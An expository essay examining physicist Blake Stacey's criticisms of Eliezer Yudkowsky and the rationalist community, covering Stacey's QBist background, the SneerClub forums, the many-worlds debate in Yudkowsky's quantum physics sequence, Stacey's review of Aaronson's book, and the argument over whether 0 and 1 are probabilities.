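# Blake C. Stacey's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong and rationalist claims about AI risk

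## Who Blake Stacey is and where the criticism appears

Blake C. Stacey is a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston who works on the foundations of quantum mechanics, the part of physics that asks what the theory's mathematics describes. Stacey has long criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The criticism starts with Yudkowsky's account of quantum physics and extends to the rationalists' use of probability and to AI doom, the claim that AI more capable than people will probably kill everyone.

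Stacey publishes physics in journals and preprints. Much of the criticism appears in forum comments, often short and usually rude, posted under the name "blakestacey" on awful.systems, an independent discussion server with forums devoted to mockery. Anyone judging the objections has to consider both Stacey's specialist knowledge and the fact that the venue is openly not meant for debate.

### A physicist of the QBist school

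Stacey's closest collaborator is Christopher Fuchs, also at UMass Boston and one of the founders of QBism, the view that a quantum state expresses one agent's degrees of belief about what that agent will experience. In 2014 Stacey edited a 2,349-page volume of Fuchs's correspondence. They have written several papers together, including "QBism: Quantum Theory as a Hero's Handbook" and "QBians Do Not Exist" (2020). *A Critical, But Hopefully Cordial, QBist Reply to Ballentine* (2023) cites at least ten of Stacey's publications, which suggests that Stacey is central to this small school.

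Part of that work is rather combative history. "Von Neumann Was Not a Quantum Bayesian" came out in a Royal Society journal in 2016. In *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism* (2019), Stacey criticizes people for defining QBism by citing the wrong papers, such as an essay that Fuchs wrote with the physicist Asher Peres in 2000. Stacey argues that "Asher Peres was no QBist" and that the essay predates and contradicts QBism.

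The rest is mathematics, including Stacey's book *A First Course in the Sporadic SICs* (2021). A SIC is an unusually symmetrical kind of quantum measurement. The probabilities of its outcomes fully determine a quantum state, and every pair of outcomes overlaps equally. Fuchs and Stacey (2025) explain in *QBism, Polishing Some Points* that at first sight no SICs should exist, because the conditions they must meet far outnumber the quantities one can adjust to meet them. Yet researchers have found them in every dimension from 2 to 196 (the dimension is roughly the number of states that a single measurement can tell apart), and in scattered higher dimensions up to 45,372. When the paper appeared in December 2025, nobody had proved that they exist in every dimension.

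In QBism, a quantum state records what one person expects to happen if they do something to a physical system, such as an electron. Textbooks usually treat the state as a description of the system itself. For a QBist, the probabilities in the state are degrees of belief, so two physicists can hold different ones about the same electron without either having a fact wrong. Fuchs and Stacey write that if the person vanished, the state would vanish too, but the electron would not. Even a probability of 1 commits only the person who assigns it and does not guarantee the outcome. Fuchs and Stacey compare it to wholeheartedly believing that a partner will never cheat, though the partner still may.

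QBists call quantum theory a user's manual for keeping one's bets on different possible measurements consistent with one another. They treat the Born rule, which textbooks present as the law that gives the probability of each outcome, as a standard that a sensible gambler tries to meet. Suppose someone has settled what to expect from measuring a particle's spin along three perpendicular directions. The rule then fixes what that person should expect along any fourth direction. If the fourth expectation seems absurd, the person may revise any of the other three, and the rule doesn't determine which. QBists regard the measuring instrument as an extension of the person, like a prosthetic hand, and the outcome as that person's own experience. They still hold that there is an external world that responds to measurement, but they deny that the quantum state describes it.

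Most physicists are not QBists, and QBism is about as far as one can get from the many-worlds interpretation that Yudkowsky favours, in which the quantum state is real, never collapses, and contains every outcome of a measurement in a separate branch. Stacey is therefore not a neutral judge of which interpretation is right. This doesn't affect objections to Yudkowsky's algebra or history, which can be checked without settling that dispute. But the complaint that Yudkowsky picked the wrong interpretation has to be argued on its merits, and Stacey's physics degree gives it no extra weight.

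Stacey was writing for the public well before most of these papers. In August 2008 the science blogger Bora Zivkovic welcomed Stacey's blog, *Science After Sunclipse*, to a blog network that Zivkovic jokingly called "The Borg". Yudkowsky was publishing essays on quantum physics that same year, but that is no evidence that Stacey was already writing about Yudkowsky. The signed criticism with a firm date appeared on awful.systems in the 2020s.

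### Yudkowsky, LessWrong and the Sequences

Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no university degree. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that set out to work on the safety of very capable AI long before large companies took an interest. He became the best-known advocate of the AI doom thesis, but many people encountered the ideas through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction whose hero applies scientific reasoning to magic.

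LessWrong grew out of a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), LessWrong was founded in early March 2009. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander joined soon afterwards and left around 2013 to start a blog, *Slate Star Codex*, which drew a large readership. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* entry names Yudkowsky and Alexander as the two great influences on the rationalists, and lists Bayesian reasoning, cognitive bias and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) among their interests.

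The Sequences are essays Yudkowsky wrote for *Overcoming Bias* that became LessWrong's first content. They are grouped by theme, meant to be read in order, and were later published as a book. They teach a whole outlook, including how to update beliefs on new evidence and what physicists should conclude about reality. The quantum physics sequence, from 2008, explains quantum mechanics to readers without a physics background and argues for the many-worlds interpretation. Because newcomers read the Sequences as a course, a mistake in them spreads further than one in an ordinary blog post, which is a fair reason for a physicist to examine them.

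### SneerClub

SneerClub began as a subreddit, one of Reddit's user-run forums. LessWrong's *Sneer Club* wiki page dates it to 2016, but also quotes a slogan about the club producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky "since 2015". The founders seem to have come from r/badphilosophy, a subreddit for laughing at bad philosophy. In an undated thread from the *r/SneerClub archives*, one member says that Yudkowsky and LessWrong kept coming up in several such subreddits without quite fitting any of them, so somebody made a single place for the material.

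Other members in the thread tell how they got there. One had studied psychology and at first found LessWrong interesting, then grew annoyed at seeing standard ideas from the field watered down, renamed and presented as new. A second came from a working-class European background and found the Silicon Valley politics alienating. A third guessed that experts were among the people most likely to get fed up with the rationalists, a description that fits Stacey well.

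The forum's second home, on awful.systems, dates from 2023, since copies of its sidebar from late 2024 and early 2026 give its age as one year and two years. Morris (2023), in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*, counted nearly 7,200 subreddits that had closed by the morning of 12 June that year to protest Reddit's plan to charge some outside apps for access to its data. A mocking forum that already distrusted technology companies had an obvious motive to leave then, but the timing only suggests a connection. Not everyone left Reddit for good, since the awful.systems sidebar links to "our twin at Reddit".

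It is clearer who runs the forum on the new server than on the old one. Stacey is one of the moderators, and some copies of threads show an M beside the name. These servers copy one another's discussions, so the same comment may appear in several places, sometimes without its author's name. David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and longtime opponent of the rationalists, was posting there regularly by 2024. *Reliable Sources*, a hostile profile of Gerard by tracingwoodgrains, also describes his comments on the Reddit forum, but those comments don't show that he helped run it.

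The target listed in the sidebar is "the TREACLES", an anagram of TESCREAL. Critics use that acronym for a group of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. A sister forum, TechTakes, criticizes the technology industry as a whole.

### Sneering and arguing

The house rule is "This is sneer club, not debate club," with an exception for amusing debate. A longer reminder to participants in the Stubsack, the weekly open thread on TechTakes, circulates in a copy that omits the author's name. It says that regulars and visitors are there "to sneer, not to bicker", that the place is for mocking the outside world, and that people who want to settle grand questions of ideology should do so elsewhere unless they can be extraordinarily funny about it.

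Read narrowly, this is ordinary moderation. Any forum with strong opinions attracts people who want to reargue its premises every week, and a moderator can reasonably decline to host them. The best statement of a more ambitious case for ridicule comes from an anonymous commenter on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing. The commenter had spent more than two years arguing politely with white nationalists in the "Culture War" thread, a weekly political discussion on the *Slate Star Codex* subreddit. It did not work, because the other side had more people and unlimited time, the liberals drifted off, and the upvotes went to the views the commenter was arguing against. On this account, calm debate favors whoever stays longest, and a forum whose members pride themselves on civility can end up making those people look respectable. The commenter had come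 to read SneerClub for relief.

Aaronson had given the opposite view in the post above those comments, *De-sneering my life*, from February 2019. He announced that he would stop reading SneerClub, after spending hours on it every week and lying awake over why two thousand Redditors were so full of hate. He wrote that the members had adopted "nastiness and bad faith as their explicit principles". One of the most persistent had insulted the mathematician Michael Atiyah in a thread commemorating him, days after Atiyah's death. Aaronson conceded that SneerClub's members had themselves begged him to stop reading, and that part of his compulsion came from an old fear that the world despises people who like science and mathematics.

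Aaronson's account is hard to dismiss as testimony about what such a forum can do to a target, but it is weak evidence about Stacey because it concerns the Reddit forum, four years before the awful.systems one existed. It also doesn't establish whether the sneers were accurate. A reader made this point to Aaronson in the comments, complaining that the charge of bad faith came with no evidence.

In a comment that SneerClub's members put in their sidebar, Yudkowsky supposed that clubs that meet to sneer at a chosen target attract bullies, even when the club is right about the target. A group that gathers to mock religious people, for example, will draw unpleasant members whether or not God exists. Yudkowsky labels this a guess about psychology. A SneerClub member says much the same in the *r/SneerClub archives*, writing that a forum built around making fun of a group will attract people who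 are hostile by disposition, however much the group deserves it, and that probably only strict moderation can prevent this.

Apart from hurt feelings, there are two complaints about SneerClub's reliability. The first is that it quotes selectively. Another commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that anyone can make a large and varied community look terrible by quoting its worst members. (The anonymous veteran of the Culture War thread answered that one could look at how many upvotes the quotations had received.) The second is that a forum closed to debate cannot correct its own errors. The same commenter said that SneerClub deleted replies from people who argued back. According to the awful.systems sidebar, deletion and bans are only for "race scientists", people who argue for innate racial differences in intelligence. Everyone else just has to be entertaining, but that is still an odd requirement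 for corrections, because a true correction is often dull.

Members do correct each other in the archived thread, even in a rationalist cause's favour. When one dismissed cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as wishful thinking, another patiently explained that fast cooling does preserve single cells and that the difficulty lies in doing it to a whole brain. But when someone wrote that opinion among the rationalists ranges "from Nazi to Nazi-curious", the reply that took up the remark built on it and did not ask for evidence. The corrections came on side issues that did not challenge anyone's contempt. A one-line sneer from a place like this, Stacey's included, is therefore very weak evidence that its target is wrong.

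Stacey's longer comments deserve a different reading. Under an August 2025 SneerClub post about Aaronson, comments signed blakestacey examine parts of Aaronson's book on quantum computing in detail, with quotations, reasons and several concessions. When the subject shifts from physics to mathematical logic, Stacey warns that it is "outside my own department" and hedges the point. The tone is still scornful, but readers can check such comments against the book, whether or not the forum allows them to argue.

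## The dispute over Yudkowsky's account of quantum mechanics

Yudkowsky began posting the quantum physics sequence on 9 April 2008. According to LessWrong's wiki entry, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, the posts are meant both to explain the physics and to clear up old confusions about it as a way to teach Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), the philosophy of science and other "basic issues in rationality". Stacey criticizes both the physics and the attempt to teach rationality through it.

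### Yudkowsky's case for many-worlds

Quantum mechanics assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible outcome. Schrödinger's equation describes how the amplitudes change over time, smoothly and without randomness. Yet a physicist who makes a measurement sees only one outcome, and the probability of seeing it is the square of the absolute value of its amplitude (the Born rule). Many textbooks connect Schrödinger's equation to this single outcome with an extra rule called collapse, under which every amplitude except the one for the observed outcome disappears at the moment of measurement.

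Yudkowsky thinks the extra rule is a mistake. He takes amplitudes to be physically real, and points out that measuring devices and physicists are also made of particles, so the same equation should govern them. Applied to the whole laboratory, the equation yields one branch in which the device shows "up" and the physicist sees "up", and another in which the device shows "down" and the physicist sees "down". The branches soon stop detectably affecting each other, which explains why nobody notices the other branches. In his view, collapse would then be an additional law of nature when the existing one already accounts for what people see. It would also be a peculiar law, since collapse would be the only fundamental process that is random, irreversible and instantaneous across any distance.

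Yudkowsky responds to the objection that dropping one rule does not justify positing countless unseen worlds. He argues that Occam's razor, properly stated, penalizes long laws rather than large universes, and that nobody rejects modern astronomy for containing too many galaxies.

He then uses the argument to criticize physicists. Many-worlds and collapse predict the same results in every experiment we can currently do, so a scientist who waits for a decisive test will never choose. A Bayesian, who starts by giving simpler theories more credence, can choose now. Yudkowsky writes in his guide to the essays, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, that many-worlds "wins outright given the current state of evidence". If that is right and physicists still haven't agreed, something must be wrong with the way science teaches people to reason. This is a much bigger claim than that many-worlds is true, and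 it requires the case for many-worlds to be obvious as well as good.

### The half-silvered mirrors

The sequence introduces amplitudes with a photon (a particle of light) and a half-silvered mirror, which lets half the light through and reflects the rest. Under Yudkowsky's rule, passing straight through multiplies the photon's amplitude by 1, and reflection multiplies it by *i*, the square root of −1.

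Put two such mirrors in an interferometer, a device that splits light along two routes and brings them back together. The photon starts with amplitude 1. After the first half-silvered mirror, the straight route has amplitude 1 and the reflected route has amplitude *i*. Each route then bounces off one ordinary mirror, which changes both by the same factor, so one can ignore it. The routes meet at the second half-silvered mirror, and each of them can reach either detector. To find the amplitude for a detector, add up the contributions from the two routes:

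| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at the first mirror | 1 × *i* = *i* | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Reflected at the first mirror | *i* × 1 = *i* | *i* × *i* = −1 |
| Sum | 2*i* | 0 |
| Sum after normalizing | *i* | 0 |
| Probability | 1 | 0 |

Detector 1 gets every photon and detector 2 gets none, as in a real interferometer with equal routes. If someone blocks the reflected route, detector 2 starts to fire, because the contribution from the straight route is no longer cancelled. It is a good example because it shows the main surprise of the theory, that possibilities can cancel, in a few lines of arithmetic.

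The rule as stated doesn't keep the total probability at 1, though. The squared magnitude of 2*i* is 4, which can't be a probability. The correct factors are 1/√2 for going straight and *i*/√2 for reflection, so two mirrors together halve each amplitude. This makes no substantive difference in the full interferometer, because every route meets two half-silvered mirrors. The same factor therefore applies to every route and leaves the ratio between the detectors unchanged, and Yudkowsky works with ratios.

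The omission does matter when one route is blocked. Half of the photons should hit the obstacle and a quarter should reach each detector. Under the unnormalized rule, the obstacle and the two detectors all get a squared amplitude of 1, which suggests that a third of the photons reach each one. The rule still correctly gives the two detectors equal shares, but a reader who applied it to the whole experiment would get a wrong answer. This is a mathematical error, though a small and easily repaired one.

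The better-known complaint is about the *i*. A commenter on SneerClub objected furiously that multiplying by *i* rotates a complex number by 90 degrees, which has nothing to do with the photon turning a corner. The comment circulates unsigned, and nothing connects it to Stacey. It has some merit as a warning to beginners, since the rule ties a right-angled turn in space to a factor that is also a right-angled turn in the complex plane, but it fails as a criticism of the physics. For a mirror that treats light from both sides alike, the factors for reflection and transmission must differ by exactly this quarter turn. If both factors were 1, each detector would have a normalized amplitude of 1, and a single photon would be certain to set off both detectors.

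Many real half-silvered mirrors are not symmetrical. Reflection from one side flips the sign of the amplitude, and reflection from the other side leaves it unchanged. In a calculation with those factors, one detector still gets everything, but which one depends on which way the mirrors face. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that readers raised this point about phase, and he correctly called it a trivial quibble that affects none of the larger arguments.

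### What Stacey objects to

Stacey states the general charge most clearly in the opening post of *Vaccinations in Book Form?*, a thread asking for good books to counter what "TESCREAL types" believe about science. Several copies of the thread omit the posters' names, but the awful.systems version identifies blakestacey as the original poster. The post lists botched genetics in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's remarks on organic chemistry, and LessWrong's failure to filter out mathematical cranks. Stacey adds that formal study sometimes matters, but that not every self-taught enthusiast is a lost cause.

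In a follow-up comment on quantum mechanics, the writer had considered compiling an "anti-Sequence reading list" to counter what the writer saw as the sequence's bad history, caricatured philosophy and mathematics "that ranges from turgid to incorrect", but no single text covers all of this, and good papers are rarely much fun. Stacey probably wrote the comment, given its subject and the way it continues the opening post, but the circulating copies are unsigned. Another unsigned remark, which also can't be firmly attributed to Stacey, is that Yudkowsky's goal is to convince readers that physicists are all wrong about physics, not to teach it.

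Stacey did make that last point under the blakestacey name, in a comparison of Yudkowsky with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. As Stacey remembers it, Kurzweil reported what scientists believed and drew wild conclusions from it. Stacey summarized Yudkowsky's approach as "Academia bad, blog posts good", saying he told readers to listen to him instead because scientists weren't rational enough to accept the truth.

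The sequence is weak on history. It presents the debate largely as many-worlds against collapse, and treats collapse as a physical event that early quantum physicists were foolish to accept. But Niels Bohr, the central figure of the Copenhagen school, did not think of the quantum state as a physical thing that could collapse. Stacey is just as rude about this sort of failing in Adam Becker's popular history *What Is Real?*, which Stacey accuses of misreporting Einstein's 1935 paper on entanglement and neglecting the ideas of the physicist and philosopher Grete Hermann.

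A related philosophical criticism is that Yudkowsky's best argument against collapse assumes that amplitudes are real, which QBists deny. If a quantum state is a physical object, its sudden collapse across the universe is a problem, but if it records someone's expectations, collapse is no stranger than a gambler revising their odds when a horse falls. Stacey favors QBism, which the sequence passes over, and so has a stake in this criticism. But at least one critic with no attachment to QBism has made the same point.

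The charge about purpose is half right. Yudkowsky did use physics to argue that scientists reason badly, and the wider agenda is clear from the wiki entry. But he didn't tell readers that physicists have the equations wrong. He also warned them early on that a sizable community of scientists rejected his realist view of amplitudes, and that he would not present the alternatives at first. The warning was fair, though it is in some tension with the later claim that the matter is settled.

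### Is many-worlds the obvious choice?

In 2014, Scott Alexander defended Yudkowsky against a blogger who had accused him of being against scientific rationality. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, Alexander sorted the accusations into four and conceded that the one about quantum mechanics was "potentially the strongest". He argued that Yudkowsky's confidence is remarkable for a question on which brilliant people disagree, but no greater than that of some experts. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch is indeed just as sure. This comparison clears Yudkowsky of crankery, but it doesn't show that his confidence is justified, because experts on the other side can be equally sure.

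Other defenders say that people with graduate training have checked the sequence over the years without finding significant factual errors. One reader, who did a doctorate under the quantum computing theorist Umesh Vazirani, agreed that collapse seems unlikely and that the whole quantum state is probably as real as we are. That reader's main criticism, almost the reverse of Stacey's, was that Yudkowsky had overstated how unusual his position was among people who know the subject.

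In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson also agreed that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if one applies the theory to the whole universe and assumes that nothing new will turn up. The second assumption bothered him. It is easy to describe a discovery that would make our branch special again: some real process, perhaps connected with gravity, that destroys the other branches. It is hard to imagine a discovery that would put the Earth back at the center of the solar system, which weakens the comparison enthusiasts like to make between doubters of many-worlds and the people who insisted that the Earth stood still. Aaronson was unimpressed by the existing models of a process that destroys branches but would not rule one out.

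In a later post, *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Aaronson moved further from the idea that there is a single best interpretation. He suggested that the best one for a given person is whichever most quickly lets them stop worrying, and that it differs between people because they bring different philosophical baggage. This position is noncommittal, but Aaronson understands the case for many-worlds perfectly well, which counts against the view that only bad reasoning keeps physicists from accepting it.

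The sharpest criticism came from Mitchell Porter, a longtime LessWrong member who had studied the subject. He argued that the sequence's central error was its claim that many-worlds is *obviously* correct, rather than many-worlds itself. In Porter's view, Yudkowsky had refuted one rival interpretation and concluded that many-worlds beat them all, ignoring a whole class of interpretations that are about as plausible by the ordinary standards of mathematical physics. One example is the work of the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, who has proposed that quantum mechanics emerges from a deterministic system at a far smaller scale. Porter wanted the other essays revised so that they no longer relied on the claim. He also had an unusual theory of his own, that consciousness depends on entanglement, but his criticism of Yudkowsky doesn't require it.

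Many-worlds also has a problem with probability, which Yudkowsky acknowledges in the sequence. Suppose a measurement has two outcomes, with Born-rule probabilities of 90% and 10%. Under many-worlds both happen, each in its own branch, so it is unclear in what sense the first is more likely. Counting branches would give each outcome a probability of 50%, which contradicts experiments. Yudkowsky said that he did not know where the Born rule came from and pointed to a speculative proposal by Hanson, his co-blogger. Deutsch and others have tried to derive the rule from principles of rational choice, but critics reply that the derivations are circular. The science writer Philip Ball (2018), in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation Has Many Problems*, goes further and calls the interpretation incoherent, partly because it leaves no single "you" to whom one outcome happens. That seems too strong,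 since people may have to give up some intuitions about personal identity. The probability problem is harder to dismiss, because physicists test quantum mechanics by checking the probabilities it predicts.

A 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* gives some idea of which interpretations of quantum mechanics physicists favor. *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and invited people attending a centenary meeting on the German island of Heligoland. More than 1,100 replied. Copenhagen was the favored interpretation of 36% of respondents, while 17% favored views on which the quantum state represents information (the group that includes QBism) and 15% favored many-worlds. Only 24% of respondents thought their favored interpretation was correct, rather than just adequate or useful.

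Fewer than one in ten of those invited answered, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. A vote also can't settle what exists. Still, the survey makes it hard to argue that many-worlds has quietly become the experts' preferred view, as some LessWrong members have suggested. It doesn't show wide support for QBism, which Stacey favors, either, since QBism is only one of a group of interpretations that together received about a sixth of the votes. Yudkowsky could reply that he predicted widespread disagreement among people who reason badly, but that reply works only if the case for many-worlds is already conclusive. It isn't, because of the missing alternatives and the trouble with probability.

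### Stacey on Aaronson's book

Stacey's most detailed criticism of this kind is a long review of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, a 2013 book based on lectures. Stacey expanded the forum comments on the book into the review in 2025.

Stacey's main complaint is that Aaronson promises a conceptual core for quantum mechanics in his book but gives a standard postulate. Aaronson presents the theory as a generalization of probability. Ordinary probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, while amplitudes may be negative or complex, and their squared magnitudes add up to 1. Stacey answers that this is the same "brute fact" found near the front of ordinary textbooks, in slightly different jargon. He is right as far as explanation goes, but he is a little hard on Aaronson as a teacher, since starting from this rule spares a beginner a great deal of calculus, though Stacey, who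 has taught the subject, found that students then needed help with matrix algebra.

Some of the other points are factual. The "free will theorem" of John Conway and Simon Kochen holds, roughly, that if the past does not fix experimenters' choices, it does not fix the responses of certain particles either. Aaronson wrote that the theorem uses the standard Bell experiment, the usual test of entanglement. Stacey notes that it needs pairs of particles with three possible results per measurement and a special set of directions, and that Conway and Kochen explain why Bell's inequalities are not enough. Stacey also says that Aaronson's shortcut to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem through computer science needs a stronger assumption than consistency. This is true compared with the modern theorem, but Gödel's 1931 version also needed a stronger assumption, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.

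Aaronson offers three reasons for preferring complex amplitudes to real ones, and Stacey rejects or weakens each. One is about counting. Describing a partly known two-state system takes four numbers in the complex theory (including an overall scale), and describing a pair takes 4 × 4 = 16. With real amplitudes, a single system takes three numbers but a pair takes ten, one more than 3 × 3, so measurements on the separate parts can never reveal everything about the whole. Stacey asks whether that would be any stranger than entanglement. Another reason is a neat mathematical property that the physicist Bill Wootters noticed, but Stacey points out that Wootters also found another that holds only for *real* amplitudes.

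The remaining reason is continuity in time. Aaronson argues that if an operation makes sense for one second, it should make sense for half a second. Every operation should therefore have a square root, meaning another operation that produces it when done twice. Consider an operation that leaves one amplitude alone and flips the sign of a second. With complex numbers, its square root is to multiply the second amplitude by *i*, because doing that twice multiplies it by −1. With two real amplitudes, it has no square root. The flip is a reflection, which turns left-handed shapes into right-handed ones. No real operation done twice can do that, because if it reverses handedness the first time, it reverses it back the second time.

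So far Aaronson seems to be right. But rotations have real square roots. A rotation by 90 degrees is two rotations by 45 degrees, and the same trick works for any angle and in any number of dimensions. Stacey's proposal is that a theory with real amplitudes should allow only rotations as changes over time. One might object that this bans reflections just to save the theory, but continuity itself bans them. A system that starts from no change at all and changes smoothly can reach any rotation, and it can never arrive at a reflection without a jump. (With one spare dimension it can even imitate the flip, as a paper cutout can be turned over on a table.)

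Stacey is right that continuity does not force amplitudes to be complex. Aaronson would need the further assumption about nature that sign flips must be possible on the two-state system by itself. However, Stacey says in a reply below the review that full quantum physics in its usual mathematical form does require complex numbers.

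## The dispute over probability and Bayesian reasoning

Rationalists and QBists such as Stacey are both Bayesians in the broad sense, in that they treat a probability as somebody's degree of belief. But in an awful.systems thread started by titotal, the user blakestacey accuses Yudkowsky of having given "very little thought to what Bayesian probability actually means".

The comments respond to two of Yudkowsky's essays from 2008, *Infinite Certainty* and *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He argues in them that nobody should be completely certain of anything, so 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. The dispute depends on what the rules of probability are for, and the two kinds of Bayesian disagree about that.

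### Bayes' rule and odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a credence in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it is:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the credence in H beforehand. P(E|H) is how likely the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how likely it is overall. P(H|E) is the credence in H given the evidence.

The calculation is easier with odds. The odds on H are P(H) / (1 − P(H)), so a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

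Yudkowsky's example uses a die and a bell. The bell rings 20% of the time when the die shows 1, and 10% of the time when it shows anything else. Before the bell rings, the odds on a 1 are 1 to 5. The bell is twice as likely to ring on a 1, so hearing it changes the odds to 2 to 5, a credence of 2/7, or about 29%.

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. E. T. Jaynes, a physicist whose work Yudkowsky admires, recommended measuring credences in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds). A claim with a credence of 1 in 10,000 starts at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 20 decibels, which raises the claim to about −20 decibels, or a credence of about 1%.

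### Yudkowsky's case against certainty

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but doubts that a person can be absolutely sure of it, since brains malfunction and memories mislead. By his standard, someone who is 99.99% confident should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks 2 + 2 = 4 may deserve that much confidence but "53 is a prime number" does not, at least if each of the 10,000 statements had to rest on a new method of checking. A confidence of 99.9999% would require a million statements, or about a year of talking for 16 hours a day.

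The second essay adds an argument from odds. A probability of 0.9999 is odds of 9,999 to 1, 0.99999 is odds of 99,999 to 1, and 1 is odds of 1 to 0, which is infinite. In decibels, the first two are about 40 and 50. A probability of 1 is infinitely far above them, although it is only 0.0001 above 0.9999 on the ordinary scale, and a probability of 0 is infinitely far below. Distance in decibels measures evidence, so no finite amount of evidence can move a probability to 0 or 1.

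Mathematicians leave infinity out of the real numbers because it breaks the rules of arithmetic, and Yudkowsky proposes leaving 0 and 1 out of the probabilities for the same reason. He also argues that odds are as legitimate as probabilities because, by Cox's theorem, all ways of grading uncertainty that meet certain reasonable conditions are equivalent.

### Stacey's objections

Stacey first objects to Yudkowsky's description of 99.99% confidence as "extraordinary". Stacey replies that one can say every day that the man ahead in the corner shop won't win the Powerball lottery. Stacey also gives a line of code that draws 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 and checks whether each is at least 0.9999, and says the answer will be "false" in all but one spot.

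The expected number of successes is one, since 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, but exactly one success occurs only about 37% of the time (0.9999^9,999 ≈ 0.368). No successes is about equally likely, and two or more occur in the remaining 26% of runs. The slip is harmless because Yudkowsky's standard was also an average. Stacey is right that high confidence is easy to justify when one knows the random process, but Yudkowsky was asking how often people reason their way to wrong conclusions.

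A reader's comment on *the dangers of zero and one*, a LessWrong post from 2013, answers him on those terms. The reader proposed checking whether a number is prime with a computer program, a printed table and a test done by hand. If the program has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the table less than 1 in 100, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is less than 1 in 100,000, even without the hand test. That seems correct, and it puts confidence well above 99.99%. The number under discussion, 1159, is not prime, since it equals 19 × 61, and the reader admitted to not having checked it.

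Stacey's clock analogy is aimed at the argument from odds. Suppose someone loves a particular clock so much that they measure every speed by the time it takes to cover a standard distance. An object at rest never covers it, so its figure is infinite, and the owner of the clock announces that zero is not a speed. This is a good reply. Converting 1 into odds gives infinity, but that excludes 1 only if one has already decided that odds can't be infinite. Cox's theorem doesn't help, because if two scales are equivalent, an endpoint that is acceptable on one is acceptable on the other. (Stacey gets a detail wrong in suggesting that neither 0 nor 1 converts into odds. A probability of 0 is simply odds of 0, as Yudkowsky says, and only the logarithm sends both ends to infinity.)

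However, the analogy to rest leaves out evidence. A moving object can stop, but no finite amount of evidence can raise a credence from 50% to 100%. The speed of light would be a closer comparison. An object with mass can accelerate forever without reaching it, but it is still a speed, and light travels at it. By that comparison, 1 is still a probability, even though evidence can't bring anyone to it.

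The objection about sums is harder for Yudkowsky to answer. An event E either happens or doesn't, so the probabilities of E and not-E must add up to 1, and Stacey asks what probability Yudkowsky can give to "E or not-E". Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, and concedes in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* that theorists would have to rederive the results that depend on all the pieces summing to 1. He answers that a real die is not certain to show a number from 1 to 6, because it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. He says one could recover certainty by using a "magical symbol" to stand for everything one hasn't considered, but he would rather find a way to do without the symbol.

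Yudkowsky is right that a die might not land on a number from 1 to 6, and his own bell example leaves out such accidents only because every textbook exercise does. But "E or not-E" holds even if a meteor strikes. If E is "the die shows a number from 1 to 6", landing on an edge is already part of not-E. The formula for odds depends on this too, since its denominator, 1 − P(H), is the probability of not-H. The comparison with infinity also fails here. Two real numbers never add up to infinity, so mathematicians can leave infinity out and still add any two numbers. But the probabilities of E and not-E always add up to 1, so without 1, "E or not-E" has no probability even though E and not-E each have one. Someone might build a workable theory like that, but in the essay Yudkowsky only says that he would like to have one.

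Another disputed case is P(A|A), the probability of A given A, which by definition equals P(A and A) / P(A) = P(A) / P(A) = 1. When a reader raised it under *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky admitted that this case gave him the most trouble. He answered that it is a ratio of two probabilities, written with a P only for convenience, and that no actual probability equals 1. Stacey rejects this answer, and his entire response is "No, you kneebiter."

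A better response is that conditional probabilities with a fixed condition obey all the rules of ordinary ones. They also become ordinary ones, because a person who learns A adopts the old P(H|A) as the new credence in H. When H is A itself, the new credence is P(A|A), which is 1. So Bayes' rule in its plain form makes people certain of whatever they have just learned, which is what Yudkowsky wants to avoid.

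The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a version of Bayesian updating for uncertain evidence. In the die example, the credence in a 1 is 28.6% if the bell rang and 15.1% if it didn't. Someone only 95% sure of having heard it would take the weighted average, 27.9%. Yudkowsky can use this version to avoid requiring certainty about evidence, but it is more complicated than the rule he teaches.

### The best defense of Yudkowsky

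Suppose someone gives a factual claim H a credence of 1. Not-H then has a credence of 0, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(not-H|E) = P(E|not-H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

This holds for any evidence whose probability was above zero. If the person had been certain that the evidence would never appear, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no answer. Either way, nothing can change their mind. Someone who started at 0.9999 can still be persuaded. Evidence that is a million times likelier if H is false cuts their odds from 9,999:1 to about 1:100, which is a credence of about 1%. Yudkowsky quotes Rafal Smigrodski, who disliked never being able to change one's mind. Statisticians have long advised against such certainty under the name of Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

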